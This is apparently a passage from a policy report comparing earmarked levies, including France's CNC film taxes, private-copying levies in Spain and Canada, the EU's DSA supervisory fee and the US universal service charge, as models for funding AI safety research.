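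In 2020 the French parliament raised the tax on streaming from 2% to 5.15% and cut the tax on television channels from 5.65% to the same rate. It also lowered the tax on discs to about 1.8% because that market was collapsing. Companies that distribute television channels to subscribers, including internet providers, pay a separate tax.

The Sénat committee gives these yields, in millions of euros.

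| Tax on | 2019 | 2020 | 2024 | 2025 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cinema tickets | 154.4 | 28.5 | 152.9 | 143.0 |
| Television channels | 298.7 | 236.7 | 258.7 | 256.6 |
| Television distributors | 193.7 | 224.4 | 205.4 | 231.5 |
| Video and streaming | 34.2 | 87.3 | 139.5 | 150.0 |
| All taxes | 681.1 | 576.9 | 756.6 | 785.1 |

The four forecasts for 2025 add up to about €781 million, and smaller taxes presumably make up the rest. According to Masséglia, the video and streaming taxes actually raised €204.5 million that year, but his figures for earlier years are also higher than the committee's, so the two sources may count slightly different things.

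Cinemas closed for much of 2020 because of the pandemic, and the ticket tax fell by 82%. The CNC's total tax income fell by only 15%, because people at home kept watching television and subscribed to streaming services, which are also taxed. A fund that relied on tickets would have had to stop most of its work or draw on its savings.

Widening the base takes repeated decisions, and the French taxes still lag behind changes in what people watch. Video platforms accounted for 60% of viewing among people aged 18 to 64 in 2024, up from 36% in 2019, but video and streaming supplied only about a fifth of the CNC's tax income. The tax on discs raised €3.8 million in 2025, and Masséglia suggests that Parliament consider abolishing it if it falls below €1 million, when it might not be worth the cost of collecting.

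Each extension also gave new payers something to bargain over. When Parliament taxed advertising on free platforms in 2016, it exempted 66% of the income of services that mainly show videos by private users, on the grounds that much of their content was amateur. A platform that qualifies pays about 1.75% of its advertising income, while Netflix pays 5.15% of its subscription income. According to Masséglia, nobody ever produced data to justify the 66% figure, which seems to have been meant to make the tax easier to accept.

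It is also unclear who is entitled to the discount. Canal+, which owns the video site Dailymotion, decided that it didn't meet the conditions, while comparable platforms claimed the discount. Masséglia wants to abolish the discount, which would raise more than €70 million a year. Television companies have also bargained, and the 2026 budget gave them new deductions from their own tax. A levy on AI revenue would presumably attract similar requests, for open models or for products in which AI plays a minor part.

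The paid-streaming tax also depends on very few companies, with the ten largest payers providing more than 95% of its revenue. This makes it cheap to collect, but gives those companies a strong incentive to challenge it legally.

### The state and the CNC's reserve

The French government has taken some of the money despite the earmarking. Between 2011 and 2017 it withdrew €340 million from the CNC's reserves. It took another €500 million in the 2025 budget, more than seven months of the CNC's tax income, and the 2026 budget bill proposed taking a further €50 million.

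The CNC's large reserves had made it an easy target. Its working capital had reached €961 million by the end of 2024, partly because of exceptional funds it received during the pandemic. The Cour des comptes, the national audit office, had already examined the reserves in *Centre national du cinéma et de l'image animée* (2023). According to the Sénat committee, the auditors considered part of them unjustified and out of proportion to those of other state grant-making bodies. Even at the worst point of the pandemic, the CNC had needed no more than €70 million of working capital. The committee's rapporteur therefore found it perfectly legitimate to move these "dormant funds" into the general budget.

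But the CNC had already promised much of the money. Producers who earn automatic support can claim it at any point over several years, and the CNC pays selective grants in stages as a project advances. It also holds €114 million from disputed television taxes, which it may have to give back. After the withdrawal, it expected to finish 2025 with €470 million, enough to cover 44% of its commitments, which must therefore exceed €1 billion. The auditors were probably right that the CNC didn't need to cover all of this at once, since its recipients would never all claim together. Still, any fund that makes multi-year grants, including one for AI safety research, will have a large balance that a finance minister can describe as spare.

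The state could take the money more permanently by capping the CNC's tax income and keeping anything above the cap. French budget law has set a general rule that taxes earmarked for state bodies should have caps, but the CNC's taxes had none when the Sénat committee reported on the 2026 budget. The finance ministry's inspectors had recommended a cap of €690 million, which on the 2025 forecast would move about €95 million a year to the state.

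During the debate on the 2026 budget, the deputy Philippe Juvin proposed caps well below the expected yield of several of the taxes. *Amendement n° I-4062*, by Maurel, Bourouaha and colleagues, would have raised three of the caps to the forecast yield, saving the CNC about €98 million. Opponents of the caps argued that existing films fund future ones, and that payers accept the charge because the money returns to their industry. Ficam, a trade body for film industry companies, adds in *Argumentaire amendement n° I-3508* (2025) that the taxes grew by 1.5% a year over twelve years, slightly less than inflation.

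The Sénat committee describes the same income as constantly rising, by 25% between 2015 and 2026. Its account and Ficam's can both be right, since they start from different years and only Ficam allows for inflation. Between 2019 and 2025 the CNC's tax income and French consumer prices both rose by about 15%, so recent growth has been roughly nil in real terms. The committee answers the argument about consent better, by saying that every industry that pays an earmarked tax could make it and that most of those taxes have caps.

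The state also supports film and television production through tax credits and reliefs, which cost €539 million in 2025 and have grown by about €400 million in ten years. French producers as a group may well have gained more from these than they lost through the withdrawals, though the credits depend on the annual budget, and the CNC's taxes are meant to be independent of it.

In autumn 2026 the argument moved on to the 2027 budget. The culture minister, Catherine Pégard, had promised at the Cannes festival to defend the CNC's funding, and the first version of the bill did not cap the CNC's resources, according to Renault's *PLF 2027 : le texte initial ne plafonne pas les ressources du CNC* (2026). But on 25 November the government tabled an amendment to take money from the CNC, Satellifacts reported in *PLF 2027 : le gouvernement revoit sa copie et souhaite ponctionner le CNC* (2026). A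 week later the Sénat's culture committee approved the bill's spending on cinema, according to Souvestre's *PLF 2027 : avis favorable de la commission Culture du Sénat* (2026).

### Too many films?

Auditors also criticise how the CNC spends its money. The Cour des comptes thinks the CNC supports more films than cinemas can show (Mouriquand, 2023). Finance inspectors found that the number of films approved for support had risen by almost 50% since the early 2000s (IGF, 2024). More than a third of the publicly funded films of 2022 sold fewer than 20,000 tickets, and nearly three quarters sold fewer than 200,000.

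These figures are awkward for the CNC, but a fund that supported only popular films would, like the Eady Levy, be paying for films that could probably have found the money elsewhere. Some of the least popular films are first films by directors who later become successful. It is more worrying that public money covered 16% of the cost of approved films in 2012 and has covered about 30% since 2020, because the inspectors believe it has replaced private investment. This is a form of substitution in which investors, rather than the government, withdraw their money when the levy's money arrives.

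Members of parliament have used the auditors' work in different ways. In *Rapport de la Cour des comptes relatif au CNC*, the deputy Labaronne cited a newer audit and asked the government how it would make the CNC manage its €800 million more carefully. According to the record of the Assemblée nationale, the government replied that the audit largely confirmed that the CNC's policy was sound. The far-right Rassemblement National is more hostile to the CNC. Its deputies' *Amendement n° 506* (Renault, 2026), from January 2026, criticised the CNC and proposed deleting nine lines from the budget's table of earmarked taxes.

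### Why the French levy lasted

The CNC is still rich because the taxes that fund it now extend beyond cinema tickets. In 2025 the ticket tax raised €143 million of its €785 million in tax income, or about 18%. Ticket tax revenue is unlikely to grow much soon, since the culture committee of the Sénat reports a marked fall in admissions that year.

It is less certain that widening the levy explains its survival. France taxed only cinemas for more than 35 years, and the levy survived without revenue from television even as admissions fell from a peak of 412 million in 1957 to 191 million in 1984. But that was a fall of 54%, while British admissions fell by 96% between 1950 and 1984, leaving British cinemas far less able to pay a levy.

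French payers also get much of their money back. The CNC spent €106 million on supporting cinemas in 2025, about three quarters of what the ticket tax brought in. Television channels pay the most, but they need programmes, and the CNC spent €290 million on making them. British cinemas got little in return for the levy once the entertainments tax was gone. These returns to payers probably did a lot to make the French taxes acceptable, but copying them for AI would be dangerous, because developers who received most of a safety levy back would be funding their own research again.

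The other explanation is political. French governments of both left and right have treated cinema as part of the national culture that shouldn't be left to the market, whereas the British government of the 1980s wanted to get out of the film business. Two countries are too few to separate the effect of political support from that of a wider tax base, and political support also helped to widen the base. French producers had enough of it in the 1980s to get television taxed, while British producers asked for the same thing and failed. With that much support, the French ticket tax would probably have survived without the television tax, but it would have been much smaller, and no finance minister would have thought it worth taking money from.

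## Levies on blank media and devices in Spain and Canada

The French film levy grew partly because Parliament kept extending it to new payers. Canadian legislators never did this for their levy on blank discs, which compensates musicians for home copying, and its income has fallen by about 99% from its peak. Spain abolished a similar levy at the end of 2011, paid the compensation from the state budget for about five years, and then restored the levy. Levy and budget funding can therefore be compared in the same country.

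Copyright normally lets authors forbid copying, but nobody can police people who copy an album or a film at home. Many countries therefore allow copying for private use and compensate the authors, performers and producers who lose sales. They fund this with a private-copying levy on the makers and importers of blank discs and copying devices, who usually add it to the price. Collecting societies then divide the money using surveys of what people copy.

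CISAC's *Private Copying Global Study 2026* (2026) puts income from the levies at more than €1 billion a year worldwide and the cost to consumers at roughly €1 to €3 per person. CISAC is an international federation of collecting societies, so it has an interest in showing that the levies are cheap and useful. But its figures also show that, after inflation, total income in 2023 and 2024 was about the same as in 2007 to 2010, even though many European countries had extended their levies to phones and tablets in the meantime.

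### Spain's levy and the campaign against it

Spanish technology companies began paying a private-copying levy in 1993, according to CEDRO, the society that represents book authors and publishers. Societies were already claiming it on blank CDs when Parliament rewrote the law in 2006 to cover digital equipment. In mid-2008 the government set new rates for many products, including recordable discs, MP3 players and phones that could play music.

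The longer list didn't help every recipient. CEDRO's total income fell by more than 40% over 2008 and 2009, and CEDRO attributed the drop mainly to the new rules. The government had presumably cut the rates on the copying and printing equipment that produced most of the book sector's money.

The levy became very unpopular once it applied to things that almost everyone owned. Todos contra el canon ("Everyone against the levy"), a coalition of internet users' and consumer groups, collected well over a million signatures, and the conservative Popular Party, then in opposition, promised to abolish the levy. People directed much of their anger at the collecting societies, especially SGAE, the largest, which represents composers, songwriters and other authors. SGAE also billed hairdressers and wedding venues for the music they played. A Spanish government evaluation described public hostility towards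 the societies and said the issue had played an important part in the election campaign.

The legal challenge came from Padawan, a small company that sold blank discs and MP3 players. SGAE had sued it for about €17,000 in unpaid levies. Padawan objected that the levy applied to every disc, whoever bought it. A hospital storing X-rays, for example, paid the same levy per disc as a teenager copying albums.

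The Barcelona appeal court referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which ruled on 21 October 2010. It held that a levy must compensate for the harm done by private copying, so a country can't charge for equipment that clearly goes to businesses or public bodies for uses other than private copying. For equipment sold to private individuals, the societies didn't have to prove that the buyer had copied anything. The Barcelona court decided the case in Padawan's favour on 2 March 2011. *El futuro incierto de la regulación española de la compensación equitativa*, a Spanish law article, follows this sequence in detail. Also in March 2011, another court annulled the 2008 order that set the rates, on procedural grounds.

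On 1 July 2011 police searched SGAE's headquarters and arrested its president and several others. Investigators suspected managers of diverting the society's money to companies linked to its digital subsidiary. The case wasn't about the levy, and a court acquitted the president years later, but it badly damaged the collecting societies' reputation when they most needed political support.

The Popular Party won the election that November. On 30 December, within ten days of taking office, its cabinet abolished the levy by decree, according to the law firm Garrigues' *Modificaciones en materia de propiedad intelectual aprobadas por el Consejo de Ministros* (2012). The levy had lasted 18 years. Since EU law still entitled rightsholders to compensation, the same decree made the state pay it from 1 January 2012. The Spanish Ministry of Education said it had changed only the method of financing.

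### Five years on the state budget

The decree's official purpose was to reduce the public deficit, yet it moved a cost from technology companies to taxpayers. *Crónica de legislación* (2013), a review of new laws in a Spanish legal journal, called this hilarious and also criticized the amount. The levy had brought in an estimated €115 million a year, or about €2.50 per resident, while the government allotted €5 million for 2012, or about 11 cents per resident.

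The levy brought the book sector alone €19.29 million for 2011, according to CEDRO. The €5 million for 2012 had to cover books, music and video together. CEDRO gave this drop as the first reason for cutting back its activities. A year earlier, it had stressed that the government called the new arrangement only provisional.

As the European Audiovisual Observatory describes the rules, the minister was supposed to set the total payment each year after hearing from the societies, using objective criteria such as the number of copies people made and the effect on sales. But the estimates for 2014 and 2015 were both exactly €5 million, according to La Marea's *El canon por copia privada se mantiene en cinco millones anuales*. It is hard to believe that these figures came from measurement. A minister who has to find the money has an obvious reason to decide what to spend before estimating the harm.

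The payments were also late. The government set the amount for 2012 in November 2013 (BOE's *Orden ECD/2128/2013, de 14 de noviembre*, 2013) and the amount for 2015 in October 2016.

Three societies representing film and television producers, screenwriters, directors and visual artists challenged the system. In September 2014 Spain's Supreme Court referred the case to the CJEU, which ruled against Spain on 9 June 2016. According to the CJEU's *Sentencia de 9 de junio de 2016* (2016), the Spanish system couldn't guarantee that the people who made private copies would bear the cost. The €5 million came from general taxation, which companies also pay. The court had used much the same principle in Padawan's case, where it protected business customers from the levy. The 2016 ruling didn't rule out budget funding, but a government would have to exclude companies from the cost.

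The Supreme Court annulled the Spanish system in November 2016. The following July the same party that had abolished the levy restored it.

### The levy's return

The new system took effect on 1 August 2017. Companies that make, import or distribute copying equipment pay a fixed sum per item through a single office, the Ventanilla Única Digital (KPMG, 2023). Businesses and public bodies can get an exemption certificate or claim a refund. This deals with the objection in Padawan's case but makes the system more expensive to run.

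The office is a non-profit association whose members are the collecting societies, according to its agreement with the Agencia Tributaria, the Spanish tax agency. The organisations that receive the levy therefore decide who is exempt from it. A technology industry association challenged parts of the 2018 decree that set this up. In 2022 the CJEU accepted the arrangement on condition that the office applied objective criteria, had no discretion to refuse an exemption, and was subject to independent appeal. These safeguards are useful for any levy that its recipients collect.

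National totals for the restored levy are hard to find, but the accounts of DAMA, a medium-sized society for screenwriters and directors, give a good idea of its scale.

| System | Who paid | Known income |
|---|---|---|
| Levy, 1993 to 2011 | Makers, importers and sellers of equipment | About €115 million a year before abolition, of which €19.29 million went to the book sector in 2011 |
| State budget, from 2012 | Taxpayers | €5 million a year for all sectors |
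| Levy, since August 2017 | Makers, importers and distributors of equipment | DAMA alone billed €5.2 million in 2022 and €4.4 million in 2023 |

In 2022 DAMA alone billed more than the state had been paying to all the societies. So the levy raised far more than the budget did, both before and after the period of state funding, although some of the original €115 million came from hospitals and offices that, under the Padawan ruling, should never have paid.

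The Spanish government that set the payment at €5 million had campaigned against the levy and was trying to cut spending during a severe recession, so Spain is not a neutral test of budget funding. Finland also pays for private copying from its budget, and in 2024 it halved the annual amount to €5.5 million, according to CISAC's *Global Collections Report*. Both governments found the payment easy to cut because it had few recipients and most voters would never notice its loss. Budget funding for AI safety research would probably be easy to cut for the same reasons.

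The Spanish cabinet abolished the levy more quickly than most budget items are abolished. Spain later restored it because EU law gave rightsholders a claim to compensation that a court could enforce. Some collecting societies also sued the state over the years of low payments. Researchers who lost income from a safety levy would normally have no enforceable claim to compensation.

### Costs and money not yet paid out

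DAMA keeps 10% of its private-copying income for administration and puts another 20% into funds for members' welfare and for promoting their work. Such funds were common enough among Spanish societies that AEVAL, the state agency that evaluated public policies, studied how the societies spent the money. Of the things the Spanish levy paid for, these funds came about the closest to serving a public purpose.

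In 2023 DAMA set aside another €886,000, a fifth of what it had billed, in case exempt buyers asked for refunds. Its income after this reserve was €3.5 million, 12.7% less than the year before, because companies sold fewer of the products on the list. A government decree updated the rates in 2023, and DAMA expected this to raise its income the following year.

At the end of 2023, DAMA held about €26 million that it had not yet paid to members or matched to particular works. This covers all its sources of income, including television and cinema, and equals about ten months of billing. Some delay is normal, because a society has to find out whose works people used before it can pay anyone. CEDRO, for example, collected €22.09 million in 2011 and planned to distribute it in 2012. But a large balance and slow payments look bad whatever the reason, and a hostile government could make the same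 argument that French ministers have made about the film fund's reserves.

### Canada's levy on blank CDs

According to the Copyright Board of Canada, the tribunal that sets copyright charges, copying an album at home was illegal in Canada before 1998, although nobody could really enforce the ban. Parliament then legalised home copying and introduced a levy on blank recording media. The Canadian Private Copying Collective, an umbrella body for the music societies, collects the levy. After deducting its costs, it distributes 58.2% to songwriters and publishers, 23.8% to performers and 18% to the makers of recordings.

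The law applies to any "audio recording medium" of a kind that consumers "ordinarily" use to copy music. Importers of blank discs wanted it to cover a product only if at least half of the copying on it was of music. In 1999 the Board decided that any use for music that wasn't negligible was enough, and the Federal Court of Appeal upheld its decision (Copyright Board of Canada, *CPCC*, 2021). The levy still exists because of this broad reading, since only 29% of the blank CDs that Canadians recorded in 2024 held music.

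Since 2008 the Board has kept the rate at 29 Canadian cents per disc, so the levy's income depends on how many discs are sold. At the end of 2008 the Board expected about C$30 million a year, according to CDRinfo's *Canada Increases the Private Copying Levy for Blank CDs*. That would require sales of roughly 100 million discs a year, but Canadians bought 1.4 million in 2024.

The table combines known income with calculations from disc sales. The peak comes from Krewen's interview with the collective's director, *The CPCC's Lisa Freeman on CMRRA's Innovation and Vision* (2025). The estimates for 2019 to 2021 come from the Copyright Board of Canada's *Tariffs of levies to be collected by CPCC in 2020 and 2021* (2019), and the figures from 2024 onwards use sales and forecasts from the Board's *CPCC* (2025).

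| Year | Blank CDs | Levy income |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | | C$38 million |
| 2008 | | About C$30 million |
| 2019 | | C$1.1 million |
| 2020 | | C$0.9 million |
| 2021 | 2.42 million | C$0.7 million |
| 2022 | 1.96 million (forecast) | C$570,000 |
| 2023 | 1.58 million (forecast) | C$460,000 |
| 2024 | 1.44 million | C$417,000 |
| 2025 | 1.27 million (forecast) | C$369,000 |
| 2026 | 1.13 million (forecast) | C$327,000 |
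| 2027 | 1.00 million (forecast) | C$290,000 |

Krewen's figure for 2023, less than C$500,000, agrees with the calculation. Sales have recently fallen by 11.4% a year, a rate that halves the income about every six years. Inflation has also reduced the value of 29 cents by roughly 30% since 2008.

A higher rate can make up for a slow decline in sales, as the American telephone charge has done for some years, but not for a product that people have stopped buying. To collect C$38 million from the discs sold in 2024, the Board would have had to set a levy of more than C$26 per disc. The average price of a blank CD in the collective's survey was 29.3 cents in 2014, almost exactly the levy, and blank CDs sold for about 50 cents in 2017. Even a much smaller increase would probably have driven away many of the remaining buyers.

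The Board also no longer has a good way to work out the right rate. It used to estimate what musicians would have earned if each home-made disc had been a commercial one, but stopped because surveys about a declining product were too unreliable. Since then it has kept the rate at 29 cents, mainly because it is already "a reality in the marketplace".

### Attempts to charge for MP3 players and phones

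When Apple's iPod became popular, the collective asked the Board to extend the levy to MP3 players, and the Board agreed at the end of 2003. Companies that made and imported the players challenged the levy in court. In a decision summarised by the law firm Harper Grey, the Federal Court of Appeal held on 14 December 2004 that the law gave no authority to charge for the memory built into a player, because a player was a device and not a medium like a blank disc.

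The Supreme Court of Canada refused to hear an appeal on 28 July 2005. By then the collective had collected about C$4 million in levies on MP3 players, according to Deeth Williams Wall's *Supreme Court of Canada confirms no levy on MP3 players*. The collective filed a new application, and the Federal Court of Appeal ruled against it again in January 2008.

Not everyone who stood to receive the money wanted it. The Wire Report's *MP3 player levy struck down, but thorny copying issues remain* (2005) reported that the collective was disappointed by the ruling, while the record companies' association, which belonged to the collective, welcomed it. The association probably did so because Canadians could legally copy music onto anything the levy covered. It may have thought a few dollars per iPod was too little in return for giving up the right to sue people who filled one with downloaded songs.

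After the courts ruled, only Parliament could extend the levy. In 2010, while legislators were reviewing a copyright bill, more than 500 artists signed letters asking them to extend the levy to MP3 players, according to the Canadian Federation of Musicians' *Ministers Deliver Lump of Coal to Canadian Music Artists*. The Conservative government attacked the idea as an "iPod tax" and refused. In 2012 it issued a regulation excluding microSD cards, the small memory cards used in phones, before the Board could decide whether they qualified.

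Opponents had a reasonable argument about who benefited. One speaker told a parliamentary committee that the levy had distributed about C$160 million to 97,000 copyright owners over ten years, according to the record on openparliament.ca. That averages C$165 a year each, and a typical musician got less because many of the owners were large publishers.

In 2018 the music industry asked the federal government to pay a copying fee on every smartphone sold in Canada, at a cost of C$160 million over four years (Wassenberg, 2018, *Canadian Music Industry Seeks $160 Million Handout For All Smartphones*). At C$40 million a year, the request was slightly more than the levy had raised at its peak. The CJEU had just ruled against this kind of funding in Spain, but it would have been an improvement for Canadian musicians. As of 2026, the levy still covered only recordable CDs, according to SOCAN Magazine's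 *Private copying still generates income for music creators*.

The collective now wants Parliament to add the words "and devices" to the law. It estimates that a levy of C$3 on each phone and tablet, which it says is the European average, would raise C$42 million a year. Japan's law also lists particular products, and its levy income is falling sharply. CISAC thinks that adding smartphones, tablets and computers could raise as much as €212.7 million a year there. Both countries wrote the technology of the time into their law, and the companies that sold the next technology then had strong reason to oppose an update. An AI levy that defined its payers by the computing power they used in training could become outdated in the same way if developers learned to build equally capable models with much less.

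### When collection costs more than it raises

In 2017 Sean Maguire, a Canadian who had bought blank CDs, objected to the levy. Using the collective's published figures, he calculated that it cost about C$1 million a year to run and that this amount hardly changed as income fell. He argued that continuing the levy made no practical sense if the whole system cost more than it brought in.

The Board rejected the objection in *Tariff of levies to be collected by CPCC in 2018 and 2019* (2017), saying that only the collective could decide whether the levy was still worth collecting. The collective replied that it wouldn't have applied for the levy if it had expected to lose money. But its estimated income for 2019 was C$1.1 million, so at Maguire's figure for costs, musicians would have received about C$100,000. By 2023 the income was below C$500,000, so the collective would have had to cut its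 costs by more than half to have anything left to distribute.

It saved some of this money by gathering less evidence. It used to survey prices in six cities two or three times a year, but by 2017 it surveyed only Toronto, once a year. It also replaced its annual survey of music copying with an occasional online one. The Board criticized the quality of the data in several decisions, and in 2025 it found that an earlier forecast of the number of songs copied had been about 40% too high, but it still approved the levy. Nobody had objected to the previous two applications, probably because the charge had become too small to be worth opposing.

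Another Canadian body in this position, the Educational Rights Collective of Canada, did close. It collected for the use of broadcasts in schools, but it always owed more than it had available and never paid rightsholders anything. Its board voted to dissolve it. The private-copying collective may be carrying on partly because it hopes to collect C$42 million a year from phones and tablets if Parliament ever changes the law, and starting again from nothing then would be much harder.

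## Two charges tested in court: the EU platform fee and the US universal service charge

Importers challenged which products the Canadian levy covered, while payers in the European Union and the United States have challenged how their levies are calculated and who may set them. The EU charges the largest online platforms for the cost of supervising them. In September 2025 a court annulled the first fees for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, but the companies did not get their money back. The United States charges telephone companies to subsidise phone and internet connections for people and places that might otherwise lack them. The Supreme Court upheld that charge in June 2025 by six votes to three.

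### How the EU fee works

The Digital Services Act, a 2022 EU law on online services, puts the largest platforms and search engines under the direct supervision of the European Commission, the EU's executive. A service qualifies if at least 45 million people in the EU, about a tenth of the population, use it each month. Their duties include assessing and reducing the risks they create, submitting to independent audits, giving researchers access to data and paying an annual supervisory fee (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

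Under Article 43 of the Act, each company's fee is a pro rata share of the cost of supervision. According to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023), the Commission estimates what supervision will cost in the following year and divides that sum among the services in proportion to their monthly users in the EU. Services that came under the rules partway through the year get a reduction. No company pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income, counting the profit of the whole corporate group. The Commission adds whatever a capped company doesn't pay to the other companies' bills. If this pushes another company up to its cap, the Commission repeats the step until it has shared out the full amount.

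Suppose supervision costs €40 million and there are four platforms, each with a different owner. All figures are invented.

| Platform | Monthly EU users | Owner's worldwide profit | Share of costs by users | Cap | Final fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 300 million | €60bn | €15m | €30m | €23m |
| Q | 250 million | €20bn | €12.5m | €10m | €10m |
| R | 100 million | €14bn | €5m | €7m | €7m |
| S | 150 million | Loss | €7.5m | €0 | €0 |

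S pays nothing because its owner made no profit, and Q pays €2.5 million less than its share. P and R must split the missing €10 million according to their users, which would bring R's total to €7.5 million. R's cap is €7 million, so P pays the remaining €500,000. P therefore pays 57.5% of the bill with 37.5% of the users. The method also needs at least one payer with room left under its cap. If P made a loss too, the other caps would add up to only €17 million, and the Commission would be €23 million short.

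### Who has paid

| Year of charge | Year it pays for | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2024 | €45.2 million |
| 2024 | 2025 | €58.2 million |
| 2025 | 2026 | €54.8 million |
| 2026 (estimate) | 2027 | €42.9 million |

Of the €45.2 million for the first year, Google's parent, Alphabet, reportedly owed €22.1 million, Meta €11 million and TikTok €3.9 million, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Together they owed more than four fifths of the total. Amazon and X were likely to pay nothing, and Techzine's *X and Amazon pay approximately no supervisory fee for European DSA* reports that Snapchat would also pay next to nothing. Meta complained that loss-making companies escaped the fee even if they had more users or made more work for the regulators, so that others "have to pay a disproportionate share of the total".

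Meta's objection had merit, but Alphabet probably bore most of the loss-makers' share of the fee. Meta earned about $23 billion in 2022, and 0.05% of that is roughly €11 million, the same as its reported fee, so Meta had probably reached its cap. Alphabet earned about $60 billion and still had room under its cap.

In a memorandum published with the regulation, the European Commission defended the cap as a measure of a company's ability to pay that legislators had chosen deliberately. It noted that the rule also suits non-profit providers, which makes sense for Wikipedia, since it is on the list and relies on donations. Using the whole group's profit also stops a company from lowering its cap by moving earnings to a subsidiary that doesn't run the platform.

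Profit is a much worse measure for a company that loses money because it is investing heavily. Amazon made a loss in 2022 but was not a poor company. The cap also takes no account of how much supervision a company needs. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, the first fine under the Act, and opened an investigation into X's chatbot Grok the following month. If X was still losing money, its competitors were paying for this supervision.

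The same problem now extends to an AI developer. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, the first chatbot it had put on the list (Hajdari, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, 2026). OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU (PPC Land, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, 2026). The obligations start at the end of December, so 2027 is the first year in which ChatGPT could owe a substantial fee. But if OpenAI is still making a loss, it will owe nothing, and Google, which has a rival chatbot, will probably pay part of the cost of supervising ChatGPT.

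A levy on AI developers with a cap based on profit would work badly for this reason. Like an excess-profits tax, it would miss developers that lose money and fall on profitable conglomerates for which AI is a sideline. A cap based on revenue would avoid most of this, as would a minimum fee for every company above a certain size, with an exemption for genuine non-profits.

### What the fee pays for

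The Commission's forecasts have been too high. It charged €58.2 million for 2025 but spent €42.6 million on the work the fee covers, mainly because it hired people later than planned, according to its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). It must deduct the difference from a later bill. Its *Overview of elements accounted for the estimation* (2026) puts the cost of supervision in 2027 at €58.5 million and subtracts the €15.7 million surplus. The Commission therefore can't build up a reserve like the one French ministers took from the film fund, but it also has little to fall back on if a court suddenly orders a refund.

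About half of the 2025 spending went on staff. Nine contracts for outside expertise, on subjects such as financial scams and the protection of minors, cost €3.5 million, or 8%. The Commission spent about €10,000 from the fee preparing the rules that give researchers access to platform data. The Act gives independent researchers a right of access that most AI evaluators lack, but it provides almost none of the money they would need to use it.

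### The General Court's judgments

Meta and TikTok sued over their 2023 fees in the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts. TikTok disputed nearly every part of the calculation, including the profit cap and the rule that makes some companies pay for others. The General Court (2025) decided TikTok's case solely on how the Commission had counted users.

Platforms count their users in different ways, and some had asked the Commission to keep their figures confidential. So the Commission estimated user numbers with data from two market-research firms, Sensor Tower and Similarweb, and attached its method to each company's bill. TikTok wanted the Commission to use the numbers the platforms had reported.

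The judges agreed with the Commission on that. The fee depends on how each platform's audience compares with the others', so a common method was fairer than several incompatible ones. But the judges held that the Commission had put the method in the wrong kind of document. The Act says that the detailed method for setting the fee must be in a delegated act, a general regulation on which the Commission consults experts from the member states and which the European Parliament and the Council can block. The 2023 regulation said only that the Commission could use platforms' reports, answers to its own requests, or any other available information. The Commission attached the actual method to individual bills, and so avoided scrutiny by the experts, the Parliament and the Council.

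On 10 September 2025 the court annulled the fee decisions for Meta and TikTok. Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025) called this a major defeat for the Commission, but the immediate effect was small. The court had found nothing wrong with the obligation to pay, and an immediate refund could have left the Commission without money for supervision. It therefore kept the annulled decisions in force until the Commission corrected its mistake, for up to 12 months after the judgment became final.

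The judgment isn't final. The Commission appealed the Meta ruling to the Court of Justice, the higher court, on 20 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment*. It also appealed the TikTok ruling. Both appeals were still pending in March 2026, and no ruling seems to have followed. The Commission could have adopted a new regulation containing its method instead, but its June 2026 cost estimate still relied on the 2023 regulation.

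By the end of March 2026, companies had filed eleven lawsuits over the fees: two over those for 2023, three over 2024 and six over 2025. Google joined the litigation over the 2024 fees, and Amazon, by then very profitable again, joined over the 2025 fees. MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026) reports that the companies object to the use of group-wide profits and to the user counts. The retailer Zalando says the Commission has overestimated its audience, producing "a distorted fee regime", according to MLex's *Zalando joins Big Tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026).

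Even so, every company paid its 2025 fee on time. Late payers owe interest at 3.5 percentage points above the European Central Bank's rate, and a few million euros is trivial for most of them. The fee has been reliable income through more than two years of litigation. A defeat on the profit cap or the sharing rule would be harder to repair, though, because the Act itself contains the cap.

### The American telephone charge

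The American charge raises far more money than the EU fee. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 requires companies that carry calls between states to contribute to universal service, the policy of making basic communications available to everyone at affordable prices. The money supports networks in expensive rural areas, discounts for low-income households, connections for schools and libraries, and rural health care. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) makes the rules.

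A private non-profit, the Universal Service Administrative Company, collects the universal service charge and pays out the money for the FCC. The chair of the FCC appoints its directors, who represent telephone companies, schools, libraries, health-care providers and consumers, among others. Both payers and recipients therefore sit on the board, but the company may not make policy. Every quarter it forecasts the programs' needs and the contributors' revenue. The FCC uses these forecasts to set the contribution factor, the percentage of revenue from interstate and international calls that contributors must pay. They almost always pass the charge on to customers as a line on the bill.

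| Period | Contribution factor |
|---|---|
| Early 1998 | About 3.2%, plus 0.7% of all telephone revenue for schools, libraries and rural health |
| Early 2000 | 5.9% |
| Early 2005 | 10.7% |
| Early 2010 | 14.1% |
| Early 2015 | 16.8% |
| Early 2020 | 21.2% |
| Early 2025 | 36.3% |
| Late 2025 | 38.1% |

The rate of the US universal service charge rose mainly because the revenue it is charged on shrank, from about $80 billion a year to about $30 billion, before adjusting for inflation. The fund grew from about $4.5 billion a year in 2000 to about $8 billion in the mid-2020s, but American prices rose by nearly 90% over the same period, so its real size hardly changed. If the revenue had kept up with prices, the rate would still be about 6%.

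People moved from long-distance calls to text messages, email and video calls over the internet, and the FCC doesn't apply the charge to internet access. It extended the charge to internet-based phone services in 2006, which slowed the decline for a while. But mobile companies sell calls and data in one package, and a company that attributes more of the price to data pays less.

The way the FCC calculates the rate also adds to the increase. Companies don't pay on the revenue they collect to cover the charge itself, so the FCC subtracts the fund's needs from the base before dividing. With $8 billion to raise from $30 billion, the rate is 8 divided by 22, or 36%, instead of 27%. This makes the rate climb faster and faster as the base shrinks. Raising the same $8 billion from a base of $20 billion would take a rate of 67%.

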